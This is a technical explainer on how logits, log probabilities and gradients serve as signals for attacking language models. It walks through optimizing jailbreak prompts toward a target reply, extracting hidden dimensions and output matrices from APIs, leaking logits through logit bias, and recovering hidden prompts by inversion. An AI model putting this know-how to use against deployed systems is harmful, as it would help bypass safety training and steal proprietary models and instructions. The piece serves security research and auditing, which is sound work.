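# Logits, log probabilities and gradients as attack signals on language models

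## How a language model scores the next token

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A chatbot builds its answer by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train most chatbots to decline certain requests. Researchers have written programs that search for prompts that get past that training or force some other output chosen in advance. Safety teams run the same searches on their own models to find weak spots before attackers do.

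Such a search changes the prompt, measures how much closer the model came to the chosen output, and keeps the changes that helped. What it can measure depends on the attacker's access. An attacker may see the model's raw scores for the next token, called logits, or the log probabilities derived from them. An attacker with deeper access can also compute gradients, which measure how the result would change if the input changed slightly. Many attackers see only the finished text. People often claim that this kind of search needs gradients. To judge that claim, we need to know where each signal arises in the computation and what it takes to read it.

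### From text to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives complete pseudocode for a GPT-style transformer, including training and text generation, in fewer than 50 lines.

The first step is to split the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Phuong and Hutter's sample sentence becomes 36 tokens if each character is a token, or 7 if each word is. In practice, models use a compromise that keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into fragments such as "ing" or "pre". *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and roughly 100,000 for GPT-4.

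A toy model with only three tokens in its vocabulary, *yes*, *no* and *maybe*, is small enough to follow the arithmetic by hand. The prompt can contain only those words, so this example uses "no maybe".

Each token has an index, which a one-hot vector represents as a list of numbers with a one at the token's place and zeros elsewhere, such as (0, 1, 0) for *no* and (0, 0, 1) for *maybe*. The model also has an embedding matrix, a learned table with one column of numbers per token. Multiplying this matrix by a one-hot vector gives the token's column, which is called its embedding. Real software usually looks the column up instead of doing the multiplication, but the one-hot form still matters because it expresses the choice of a token as numbers, so we can differentiate a formula with respect to that choice. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Phuong and Hutter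 note that without this vector, the prompt would be an unordered bag of words.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between positions, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-style models restrict attention so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The final layer's output at the last position is called the last hidden state, h, and the model predicts the next token from this vector alone.

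One more matrix, W, turns h into the logits z = Wh. W has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with h. Suppose that for "no maybe" the layers produce h = (2, 1), and that the rows of W are (1, 0) for *yes*, (0, 1) for *no* and (1, −2) for *maybe*. The logits are then 2, 1 and 0. As in real models, h is shorter than the list of logits. Carlini and colleagues report that the LLaMA models have hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and produce 32,000 logits.

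### From logits to a sampled token

Logits can be any size and need not sum to anything. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the result. For the toy vocabulary the exponentials add up to 11.107, which gives:

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log probability |
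|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| no | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| maybe | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The gaps between tokens survive the conversion, and only the common level of the logits drops out.

The model now draws a token. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. At τ = 0.5 the toy model would draw *yes* about 87% of the time and *maybe* less than 2% of the time. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the model always draws the most likely token. The program appends the drawn token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

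Whether logprobs describe the model before or after the temperature adjustment depends on the software. Version 1 of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, computes them from the raw logits, before temperature or any trimming of unlikely tokens, according to the user-forum thread *How to get probs directly*. A user who sets τ = 0.5 in that version would still see −0.41 for *yes*.

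The model computes logits by multiplying h by W, and converts them to log probabilities in the next step. It then produces text by drawing a token from those probabilities, which discards most of the information. Someone who reads "yes" cannot tell whether *maybe* had a probability of 0.09 or 0.0009. A single query that returns the log probabilities shows which. Estimating a probability of 0.09 from text alone, with a standard error of one percentage point, would take around 800 repeated draws.

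Commercial services have mostly returned scores for only some tokens. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API (the interface through which other programs send it requests) returned the full set of logits. APIs usually returned top-k logprobs, the log probabilities of the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, the reply would omit the toy model's *maybe*. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on auditing models by comparing their output scores, reports that some hosts return the top logits and others return log probabilities, with cut-offs that differ between hosts.

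### The target loss

A prompt search needs a single number that falls as the model gets closer to the chosen output. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, build it from the probabilities above. The probability that the model writes a given target string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the target tokens before it. The target loss is the negative logarithm of that product, and since logarithms turn products into sums, it is a sum of negative log probabilities. For a target of two tokens, t₁ and t₂:

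L = −log p(t₁ | prompt) − log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁)

Suppose the target is "yes maybe". After the prompt, *yes* has a log probability of −0.41. The model then computes new logits with *yes* appended to the prompt, say 0 for *yes*, 2 for *no* and 1 for *maybe*. *Maybe* now ranks second, with a log probability of −1.41. The target loss is 0.41 + 1.41, or about 1.82, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.665 × 0.245, or about 0.16.

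Suppose that replacing one prompt token with another, called a token swap, raises the first logit of *yes* from 2 to 3 and leaves all other logits unchanged. The log probability of *yes* rises to −0.17 and the loss falls to about 1.58, so the search would keep the swap. A real swap would change the scores at both steps, and not always in the same direction. Losses can be compared between two prompts for the same target, but not between a short target and a long one, because each extra target token adds a term that is zero or more.

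A language model can score a long target in a single run. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the model computes a next-token distribution at every position of its input at once. Someone who runs the model can append the target to the prompt, run the model once, and read the probability of each target token from the distribution at the position just before it. This does not work through an API that returns scores only for tokens the model generates.

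Zou and colleagues chose the opening words of a cooperative reply as the target, expecting that a model which starts that way will usually continue. They considered a complete answer but rejected it because many different answers would serve the attacker equally well, and a complete answer ties the search to a single request. They also warn against shortening the target to a single agreeable word, since a prompt could make that word likely just by changing the subject. The target loss is a proxy for the attacker's goal, and a low value guarantees only that the target words have become likely.

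A chatbot's input surrounds the user's words with the operator's instructions and the markers that separate speakers. The loss depends on the entire input, but the search can change only the positions that the attacker controls.

### Forward and backward passes

Everything so far takes one forward pass, a run of the model from input to logits. A forward pass shows how good a prompt is. With forward passes alone, finding a change that improves the prompt requires trying changes and running the model again for each one.

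A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the model, using the chain rule to find how much the loss would change if each intermediate number changed slightly. For a single target token, it first computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which is that token's probability, minus one if the token is the target. With *yes* as the target, the three derivatives are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so raising the logit of *yes* lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it.

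The next step goes back through W. Each number in h affects the logits through one column of W, so its derivative is the sum of the logit derivatives weighted by that column. For the toy model, this gives −0.245 for the first number in h and 0.065 for the second, so slightly increasing the first would make *yes* more likely and slightly increasing the second would make it less likely. The same process continues back through the layers to the embeddings of the prompt tokens, then through the embedding matrix to the one-hot vectors. Machine-learning software computes all these derivatives automatically once the forward computation is in place.

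Each backward step uses the model's weights, the learned numbers in its matrices, and most steps also use intermediate values from the forward pass. Someone who receives only the model's outputs has neither the weights nor these values. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) lists the model's parameters as the requirement for any attack that carries gradients back to the input.

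Training and prompt search both use backward passes, but they take derivatives with respect to different variables. Phuong and Hutter's training algorithm adds up the negative log probability of each next token in a document, which is the same formula as the target loss. It then takes the derivatives with respect to the weights, θ, called parameter gradients, and moves the weights a small step against them: θ ← θ − η∇loss(θ), where η sets the size of the step. A prompt search holds the weights fixed and takes the derivatives with respect to the input, which gives an input gradient.

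The two gradients also differ in size and in how directly they can be used. A parameter gradient has one entry for every weight, which is billions in a large model. An input gradient, taken with respect to the one-hot vectors, has one entry for every vocabulary token at every prompt position that the search may change, which is 640,000 entries for 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000. Training can follow the parameter gradient directly because weights can change by small amounts. An attack cannot follow the input gradient in the same way, because it has to replace one whole token with another, such as *no* with *maybe*, while the gradient describes a small step between the two that does not correspond to any actual prompt.

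### Levels of access

Security researchers sort attackers by how much of this computation they can see. The narrowest version of the scheme, which the 2023 survey uses, has three levels:

| Access | What the attacker gets | Can the attacker compute the target loss? |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, and with them logits, log probabilities, gradients and text | Yes, exactly |
| Grey-box | Text with output scores (logits or log probabilities, often only the top k) but no internals | Yes, if the scores cover the target tokens |
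| Black-box | Text only | No; repeated sampling gives an estimate |

Other papers define these terms differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) counts any limited view of a model's inner workings as grey-box, including the activations of its neurons. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) goes further and includes permission to fine-tune the model on one's own data. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, departs from all of them in its taxonomy of attacks on predictive models. It divides black-box attacks into "score-based" attacks, which use confidence scores or logits, and "decision-based" attacks, which use only the final label. It reserves grey-box for attacks that rely on partial knowledge of the system, such as the architecture without the parameters.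 An attack described as black-box can therefore rely on log probabilities throughout.

Computing gradients does not strictly require a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which an outside auditor can run any computation on the model, including backward passes, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They also list which techniques each level of access makes possible. Gradient-based attacks need white-box or de facto white-box access, and attacks guided by output probabilities need at least grey-box access. Searches that use no gradients, and attacks developed on one model and then tried on another, need only the ability to send queries. The list covers only feasibility, so experiments are needed to measure how well the methods work and how many queries they use.

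Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, has access to all three signals. They can compute gradients by loading the weights into an ordinary machine-learning library. Software built for fast text generation can restrict access to the signals, but the obstacles are small. According to the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, vLLM returns at most 20 logprobs per token by default, but the person running it can raise the limit to the entire vocabulary; generation slows down nearly in proportion to the number requested. Getting raw logits requires editing the source code, which several users have done, according to the thread *How to obtain the logits of LLM*. An attacker whose target returns only text can also use an open-weight model as a surrogate, running the full computation on it, including gradients, and then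 trying the resulting prompt on the target.

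## Logits and log probabilities compared

A log probability is a logit minus a number that all the tokens share. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives:

logprob_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) analyse the subtracted term, the log-sum-exp, in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*. For the toy model's logits of 2, 1 and 0, it is log 11.107, or 2.41. The log-sum-exp is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 10.4 for 32,000 tokens.

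### The constant that softmax removes

Adding 5 to every toy logit gives 7, 6 and 5. Each exponential grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and so does their sum. The log-sum-exp therefore also rises by 5, from 2.41 to 7.41, so the log probabilities stay at −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

Software relies on this property to avoid overflow. The largest number in 16-bit half precision is about 65,500, so the exponential of any logit above roughly 11 overflows. Programs usually prevent this by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials. Blanchard and colleagues analyzed the rounding errors and found the shifted formulas about as accurate as the originals.

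Log probabilities preserve the differences between logits, because the log-sum-exp cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another. A full vector of log probabilities therefore determines the logits up to one additive constant. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes this geometrically. If each token has its own axis, logit vectors that differ only by a constant added to every entry lie on one diagonal line and give the same probabilities. Subtracting the average log probability from each entry gives the point on that line whose entries sum to zero. For the toy model, the average is −1.41 and the point is (1, 0, −1). The actual logits are all higher by 1, and no calculation on the log probabilities alone can recover that difference.

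The constant can also change from prompt to prompt. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) point out in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that subtracting the same vector from every row of the output matrix W leaves all probabilities unchanged. Subtracting (1, 0) from the toy model's rows lowers all its logits by 2, to 0, −1 and −2, because the first number in the hidden state h is 2. If another prompt made that number 3, all the logits would fall by 3. Someone who sees only probabilities cannot tell the two versions of W apart.

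Ordinary training doesn't determine the constant, since the training loss doesn't depend on it. Some developers constrain it anyway to stop logits from growing out of control during training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes two methods, z-loss and μ-centering. Z-loss adds a penalty proportional to the square of the log-sum-exp. The penalty is zero when the log-sum-exp is zero, which is also when logits equal log probabilities. μ-centering subtracts the average row of W from every row after each training step, which keeps the average logit at zero for every prompt.

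If a developer used μ-centering and has not altered the output layer since, an attacker who knows this could recover the actual logits from a full vector of log probabilities by the averaging step above. With z-loss, the reconstruction would be approximate, because training only pushes the log-sum-exp towards zero. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that z-loss still permits very large negative logits.

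All of this concerns the logits that enter the softmax. Serving software can modify the model's original logits before then, for example to forbid certain tokens. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that the engines in its case study compute the returned log probabilities after such modifications. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 would double every difference between them, so an attacker who didn't know about the temperature would reconstruct the wrong logits.

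### Which score a search should follow

An attacker who wants the model to write *yes* might try to push up the logit of *yes*. The toy model shows why this is a poor objective:

| Logits (yes, no, maybe) | Logit of *yes* | Probability of *yes* | Loss for *yes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| (7, 6, 5) | 7 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| (2.5, 3, 0) | 2.5 | 0.366 | 1.00 |
| (1, −1, −2) | 1 | 0.844 | 0.17 |

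Suppose a token swap changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (2.5, 3, 0), where the first two values belong to *yes* and *no*. The logit of *yes* rises by 0.5, but the logit of *no* rises by 2, so the probability of *yes* falls from 0.665 to 0.366. A search that maximizes only the logit of *yes* would keep this swap. It would also reject a swap that changed the original logits to (1, −1, −2), which lowers the logit of *yes* but raises its probability to 0.844.

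Comparing the target's logit with that of the highest-scoring other token is better, because the constant cancels. The target loss for a single token is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus the target's logit. By the bounds on the log-sum-exp, this loss is at least the target's shortfall behind the top-scoring token, and at most that shortfall plus the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With logits (2.5, 3, 0) and the first token as the target, the shortfall is 0.5 and the loss is 1.00. The loss also depends on the logits of all the weaker tokens, which matters when thousands of them each have a little probability.

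Summing raw logits over a target string adds a different arbitrary constant at each position, so log probabilities are better suited to searching for a target string. An attacker with the full logit vector at each position can compute the same log probabilities, and therefore the same loss, by applying log-softmax.

### The gradient at the output

The logit derivatives that start the backward pass follow from the expression for the loss. For a target token t:

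L = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_t

Differentiating the log-sum-exp with respect to z_i gives exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the softmax probability p_i. Differentiating −z_t gives −1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Writing y for the one-hot vector of the target, the result is:

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i

With *yes* as the target, the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), as in the earlier backward pass. The entries sum to zero because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss. According to this gradient, raising the logit of *yes* by 0.1 should lower the loss by about 0.034, and recomputing the softmax gives a drop of 0.032.

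The formula contains only probabilities and the attacker's own choice of target. Anyone who sees the full distribution can compute this gradient without the weights and without a backward pass. What they can't compute is how to move the logits in the direction it gives, because they control the prompt and not the logits. The chain rule separates the two parts:

∂L/∂x = Jᵀ(p − y)

Here x is the input, written as one-hot vectors or embeddings, and J is the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each number in x. J depends on the weights in every layer.

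The last layer alone shows that outputs don't determine J. In the toy model, the gradient at h was −0.245 and 0.065. Suppose a second model has the same h = (2, 1), but the rows of its W are (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0). Its logits are also 2, 1 and 0, so it returns the same probabilities and has the same p − y, but its gradient at h is −0.212 and 0. Lowering the second number in h makes *yes* more likely in the original model but has no effect in the second. An attacker who received only this one set of probabilities could not tell which model had produced it.

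The logit gradient is also a poor substitute for what is missing. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured how much of this gradient survives multiplication by W in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. Between 95% and 99% of its length lay in directions that the multiplication cancels. The cosine similarity between the surviving part and the original gradient was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 means the same direction.

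The 2026 paper *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* disputes the conclusion about training that Godey and Artzi draw from this. It reports that removing the cancelled part from the updates to W raised the validation loss from 2.26 to 2.89, so training does use it. This objection doesn't apply to prompt search, where W stays fixed and the cancelled part has no first-order effect on anything the attacker controls. However, the 95–99% figure comes from ordinary web text and could differ for the unusual prompts and targets of an attack.

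### What top-k truncation hides

An API that returns top-k logprobs omits the values for all other tokens, so the attacker can only bound them. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out what an attacker can still determine from a single reply.

All probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the visible ones from 1 gives the total hidden probability. No hidden token can be more probable than this total or than the least likely visible token, because the reply lists the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, the toy model's reply shows 0.665 and 0.245, which leaves 0.090 for *maybe*, the only hidden token. In a real vocabulary, the remainder is split among tens of thousands of tokens, and the reply doesn't show how.

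Suppose an API returns 20 log probabilities, the lowest of them −6. A target token missing from the list has a probability of at most e⁻⁶, about 0.0025, so its loss is at least 6, with no upper bound. A token swap that cut the loss from 30 to 7 would leave the target off the list, and the attacker couldn't tell it from a useless swap. This is a serious limitation because attackers usually pick targets that the model is unlikely to write, so a search may well start with its target off the list.

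Truncation affects the logit gradient much less than the loss. In the same example, the target's entry in p − y lies between −1 and −0.9975 whether its loss is 7 or 30, and the other hidden entries add up to no more than 0.05. The attacker therefore knows p − y almost completely but still can't measure progress in lowering the loss.

The share of probability that the list covers varies considerably. *HALT* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements from log probabilities, reports that the top 20 tokens held 95–99.7% of the total across 12 models. Nie and colleagues found lower coverage in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained further on mathematics. Over 3,200 prompts, the tokens outside the top 20 held 17.6% on average. High coverage helps someone estimate the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't help an attacker whose target is outside the list.

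Truncation also changes which kind of score is more useful. A full logit vector contains everything in a full vector of log probabilities, plus the constant. The top k logits don't contain everything in the top k log probabilities, because computing the log-sum-exp requires all the logits. If an API returned only the toy model's top two logits, 2 and 1, the attacker would know only that the third was no higher than 1. The probability of *yes* could then be anywhere from 0.576 to 0.731, and its loss anywhere from 0.31 to 0.55, even though the API returned its logit. The top two log probabilities would give its loss exactly.

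Nie and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the largest share of probability that the hidden tokens could hold. For V tokens in the vocabulary, a k-th logit of τ, and visible exponentials that sum to Z_A, it is:

U = (V − k) exp(τ) / (Z_A + (V − k) exp(τ))

The hidden share reaches its upper bound, U, when every hidden token ties with the last visible one. For the toy model, U is 0.212, while the actual hidden share is 0.090. For the Qwen3 model, which has a vocabulary of 151,936, U averaged 0.908 at k = 20 and 0.809 at k = 100. Given only the top-20 logits, the hidden share could therefore be anywhere between zero and about 91% on average. The top-20 log probabilities would have given it exactly, so top-k log probabilities are clearly better for measuring a target loss.

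That advantage disappears if someone rescales the visible probabilities to sum to 1. People often do this in distillation, where they train a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives an example with 12 tokens and k = 4. The rescaled probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the other eight tokens hold 20% of the true probability. Lowering the four visible logits by log 6 raises that hidden share to 60%. This halves the top token's true probability from 0.40 to 0.20 and adds 0.69 to its loss, but an attacker using the rescaled values would see no change.

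Knowing W can narrow the possible values of the hidden logits, since they come from the same h as the visible ones. After rescaling, k values give k − 1 differences between logits, and each difference is one linear equation in the d unknown entries of h. Solving for h takes d equations, so k must be at least d + 1. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on seven open-weight models with hidden sizes from 2,048 to 8,192, and recovered the full distribution to within numerical error once k reached d + 1. At a hidden size of 2,048, that takes 2,049 values, about a hundred times as many as a top-20 reply contains.

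### A leak of the lost constant

Log probabilities alone don't reveal the additive constant, but Chen and Gong showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) that logit bias, a feature of some APIs, can expose it. Logit bias lets users make particular tokens more or less likely by adding numbers of their choice to those tokens' logits.

In exact arithmetic, an attacker could not use logit bias to find the constant. Raising every logit by 5 also raises every biased logit by 5, so the same token still ranks first. Carlini and colleagues ran into this limit in 2024 when they used logit bias to reconstruct logits from commercial APIs. They could recover the difference between each token's logit and that of a reference token, but had to set the reference token's logit to zero.

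But computers round the results of addition. The standard 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent are further apart as they get larger. When the software adds a bias to a logit, the rounding therefore depends on the logit's size. Two logit vectors that differ only by a constant can round differently, so the model can choose different tokens under the same biases even though its unbiased log probabilities are identical. Chen and Gong used this effect to recover actual logits from the chosen tokens alone. One recovered logit, together with all the differences between logits, gives the complete vector for that prompt.

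Their proof of exact recovery needs several assumptions:

- The logits are identical every time the attacker repeats the prompt.
- The software adds each bias in a single, correctly rounded 32-bit operation.
- It always picks the highest-scoring token and breaks ties in a fixed order.
- The attacker knows a range that contains the logits, and the permitted biases are large enough for that range.

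Under these conditions, 52 queries that each return one token are enough to recover two logits exactly.

Chen and Gong tested the method on 11 public models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters, using 64 prompts for each. With one range per model, set in advance from other prompts, it recovered the logits in 504 of 704 cases, which were all the cases where the logits fell inside the range. In the other 200, it gave 103 wrong answers and 97 non-answers, so a wrong guess about the range can produce a wrong result without warning. They also ran Qwen3-0.6B on their own machines with three common serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. A version of the method that tried two ranges and several pairs of tokens succeeded on all 128 prompts with each program, using about 118 calls per prompt on average.

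They did not measure how many commercial services have the leak. The assumption of identical logits looks the most doubtful for those services. In one of their experiments, 15 of 16 recovered pairs changed when the software processed prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time. Finlayson and colleagues had also found in 2024 that OpenAI's API could return slightly different probabilities for the same query.

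Subtracting the largest logit before adding any bias fixes this. Chen and Gong compared shifted copies of the same logits under identical biases and found 2,578 cases where the copies led to different tokens. Subtracting the maximum before the bias removed all of these cases, while subtracting it afterwards, as ordinary softmax code does, removed none. The fix didn't change the chosen token under any of the 9,216 random biases they tried, but it changed some choices when they set biases to make two tokens nearly tie.

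The recovered constant helps in copying a model's output layer, because it supplies the part shared by all rows of W, which probabilities don't reveal. Chen and Gong demonstrated this on a model with 260,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 512 tokens. The constant doesn't help a prompt search, because the target loss is the same whatever its value.

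## What output scores reveal without any search

Chen and Gong recovered the additive constant from outputs alone, without optimizing a prompt. Other attacks that only read outputs can reveal a model's width, recover the text of a hidden prompt, or detect things in an image that the model's answer leaves out. They work because the model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter hidden state, so a long list of scores contains nearly all the information in that state.

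### Counting the hidden dimension

Consider a model with a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and a hidden state of two numbers. The rows of its output matrix W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 1). Three prompts give these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden state | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

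An observer who sees only the logits can work out that the third row is the second minus the first. Some such relation had to exist, because every pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by W preserves weighted sums. The rank of a collection of vectors is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rank stops at 2, the hidden dimension, however many prompts the observer sends.

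The log probabilities have rank 3. The log-sum-exp values of the three rows are 4.44, 7.07 and 3.92, and normalization subtracts each value from its own row. The second row of log probabilities minus the first is (−0.63, −3.63, −1.63, 0.37, 0.37). The third row of log probabilities is (−1.92, −4.92, −2.92, −0.92, −0.92), which is 1.29 lower than that difference in every entry. Normalization therefore adds one direction, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), to the two that come from W, unless a weighted sum of W's columns already gives that vector. Subtracting the average from each row, or subtracting the log probability of one fixed token, removes the extra direction and brings the rank back to 2.

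In a real model, rounding errors mean that no vector is an exact weighted sum of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how far a collection of vectors extends in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop appeared only after they had collected more than 2,048 logit vectors, when the number of large singular values stopped growing. The method works with scores for any set of tokens larger than the hidden dimension, so it doesn't require the whole vocabulary.

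For five of six open models, the method measured the hidden dimension to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it measured 757 instead of 768. The researchers examined that model's hidden states directly and found that they varied in only 757 directions at the model's default precision. The other 11 directions appeared at higher precision but were much weaker. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model uses, which can be fewer than it has.

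### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Commercial APIs returned about five log probabilities per reply, so an attacker first had to assemble complete vectors from many replies. Carlini and colleagues did this by using logit bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, where they could compare each one with the most likely token. At four tokens per call, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 calls per vector.

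They also showed that much tighter limits would still leak. Suppose an API returns only the top token's log probability, y, and the only permitted bias is −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 frees some probability, so the top token's log probability rises slightly, to y′. The other token's original probability is then:

p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

In the earlier three-word example, lowering the logit of *no* from 1 to 0 raises the log probability of *yes* from −0.41 to −0.24, and the formula gives the correct probability for *no*, 0.245. This method takes one call per token and is much less precise than the top-five method, giving about 6 correct bits per logit instead of 23.

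OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed the dimensions that the attack found:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

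The last column refers to W itself. The calculation that produces the singular values also produces a matrix equal to WG, where G is an unknown square matrix as wide as the hidden state. Outputs alone can't determine G, because doubling the first number in every hidden state and halving the first column of W would leave all the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues needed the real weights to find the best-fitting G and check the match. The average error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, a randomly initialized matrix differed from the real weights of their open models by about 0.02.

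The attack also revealed whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, one of which most language models use to rescale the hidden state just before multiplying it by W. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed learned vector, which hides the missing dimension. Subtracting the average logit vector across all queries cancels the fixed vector, so the rank falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm and stays the same if it uses RMSNorm. The rank computed from the logprobs of ada and babbage fell by one, which indicates that both use LayerNorm.

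The attack recovered none of the other layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to them. The stolen matrix WG is therefore of limited use in a prompt search. An attacker can use it to compute the gradient at the last hidden state, up to the same unknown G, but needs the weights of every earlier layer to backpropagate that gradient to the prompt.

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness and applied it to a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs, which they estimated cost under $1,000, and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only increase the measured rank.

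That guess is weaker than the measurement because hidden sizes aren't always powers of two. The 1,536 measured for babbage-002 isn't one, and neither are two of the sizes used in the LLaMA family. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 have about that many parameters. They acknowledged that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to them.

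### Recognizing a model by its scores

The same geometry has legitimate uses, such as identifying which model produced an output. In the five-token model, every logit vector satisfies C = A + B, D = A − B and E = 2A + B. A model with a different W satisfies different relations, so the set of vectors a model can produce works as a signature. An auditor collects enough of a model's outputs to span this set, then checks whether a new output is a weighted sum of them, without needing to know the prompt that produced it.

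Finlayson and colleagues tested this on saved training checkpoints of Pythia-70m, a small open model. An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fitted only that checkpoint's signature, not those of any others, including the ones just before and after it. A customer could use the same test to check whether a service is secretly running an open model whose license forbids commercial use. Adding a hidden prompt would not disguise the model, because a prompt changes h but not W.

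A customer who repeats the measurements over time can also detect updates that the provider hasn't announced:

| Scores for the same prompts | Signature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | New hidden prompt, or training that left W alone |
| Changed | Changed by a low-rank amount | Update with LoRA, a cheap fine-tuning method |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

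The LoRA row is a proposal, since Finlayson and colleagues left the algorithm for detecting such changes to future work. A matching signature is strong evidence that two models are related, because unrelated models are very unlikely to share one. The lack of a match doesn't rule out copying, since a provider could fine-tune the copied model slightly to avoid one. Providers could also fake the dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding columns to its output matrix and feeding them random noise.

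For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the signature would cost $512 if the API always gave the same answer to the same query, and $2,724 if it switched among four slightly different answers, as OpenAI's API appeared to do. Whoever collects the signature can publish it for others to use. Anyone who has it can reconstruct a complete output with about 800 API calls instead of 20,000 or more.

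### Recovering a hidden prompt

Many services put secret instructions in front of the user's message. Those instructions affect h, and therefore every score. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how long a word's effect on the scores lasts. They took 100 texts from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the next-token distributions before and after. The difference faded as the swapped word got further from the end of the text when they used a measure that gives most weight to likely tokens, but a difference remained when they counted how many bits of the stored numbers had changed. The traces of earlier words were mostly in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which rarely appear in the generated text.

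They trained a second model, called an inverter, to turn these traces back into text. They ran Llama 2 7B on 2.33 million prompts and stored each prompt with the next-token distribution it produced. The inverter was T5-base, a 222-million-parameter model that reads one sequence and writes another. It expects embeddings of 768 numbers each, so they cut the 32,000 log probabilities into 42 pieces of that length and passed each piece through a small network. The inverter then learned to write out the prompt.

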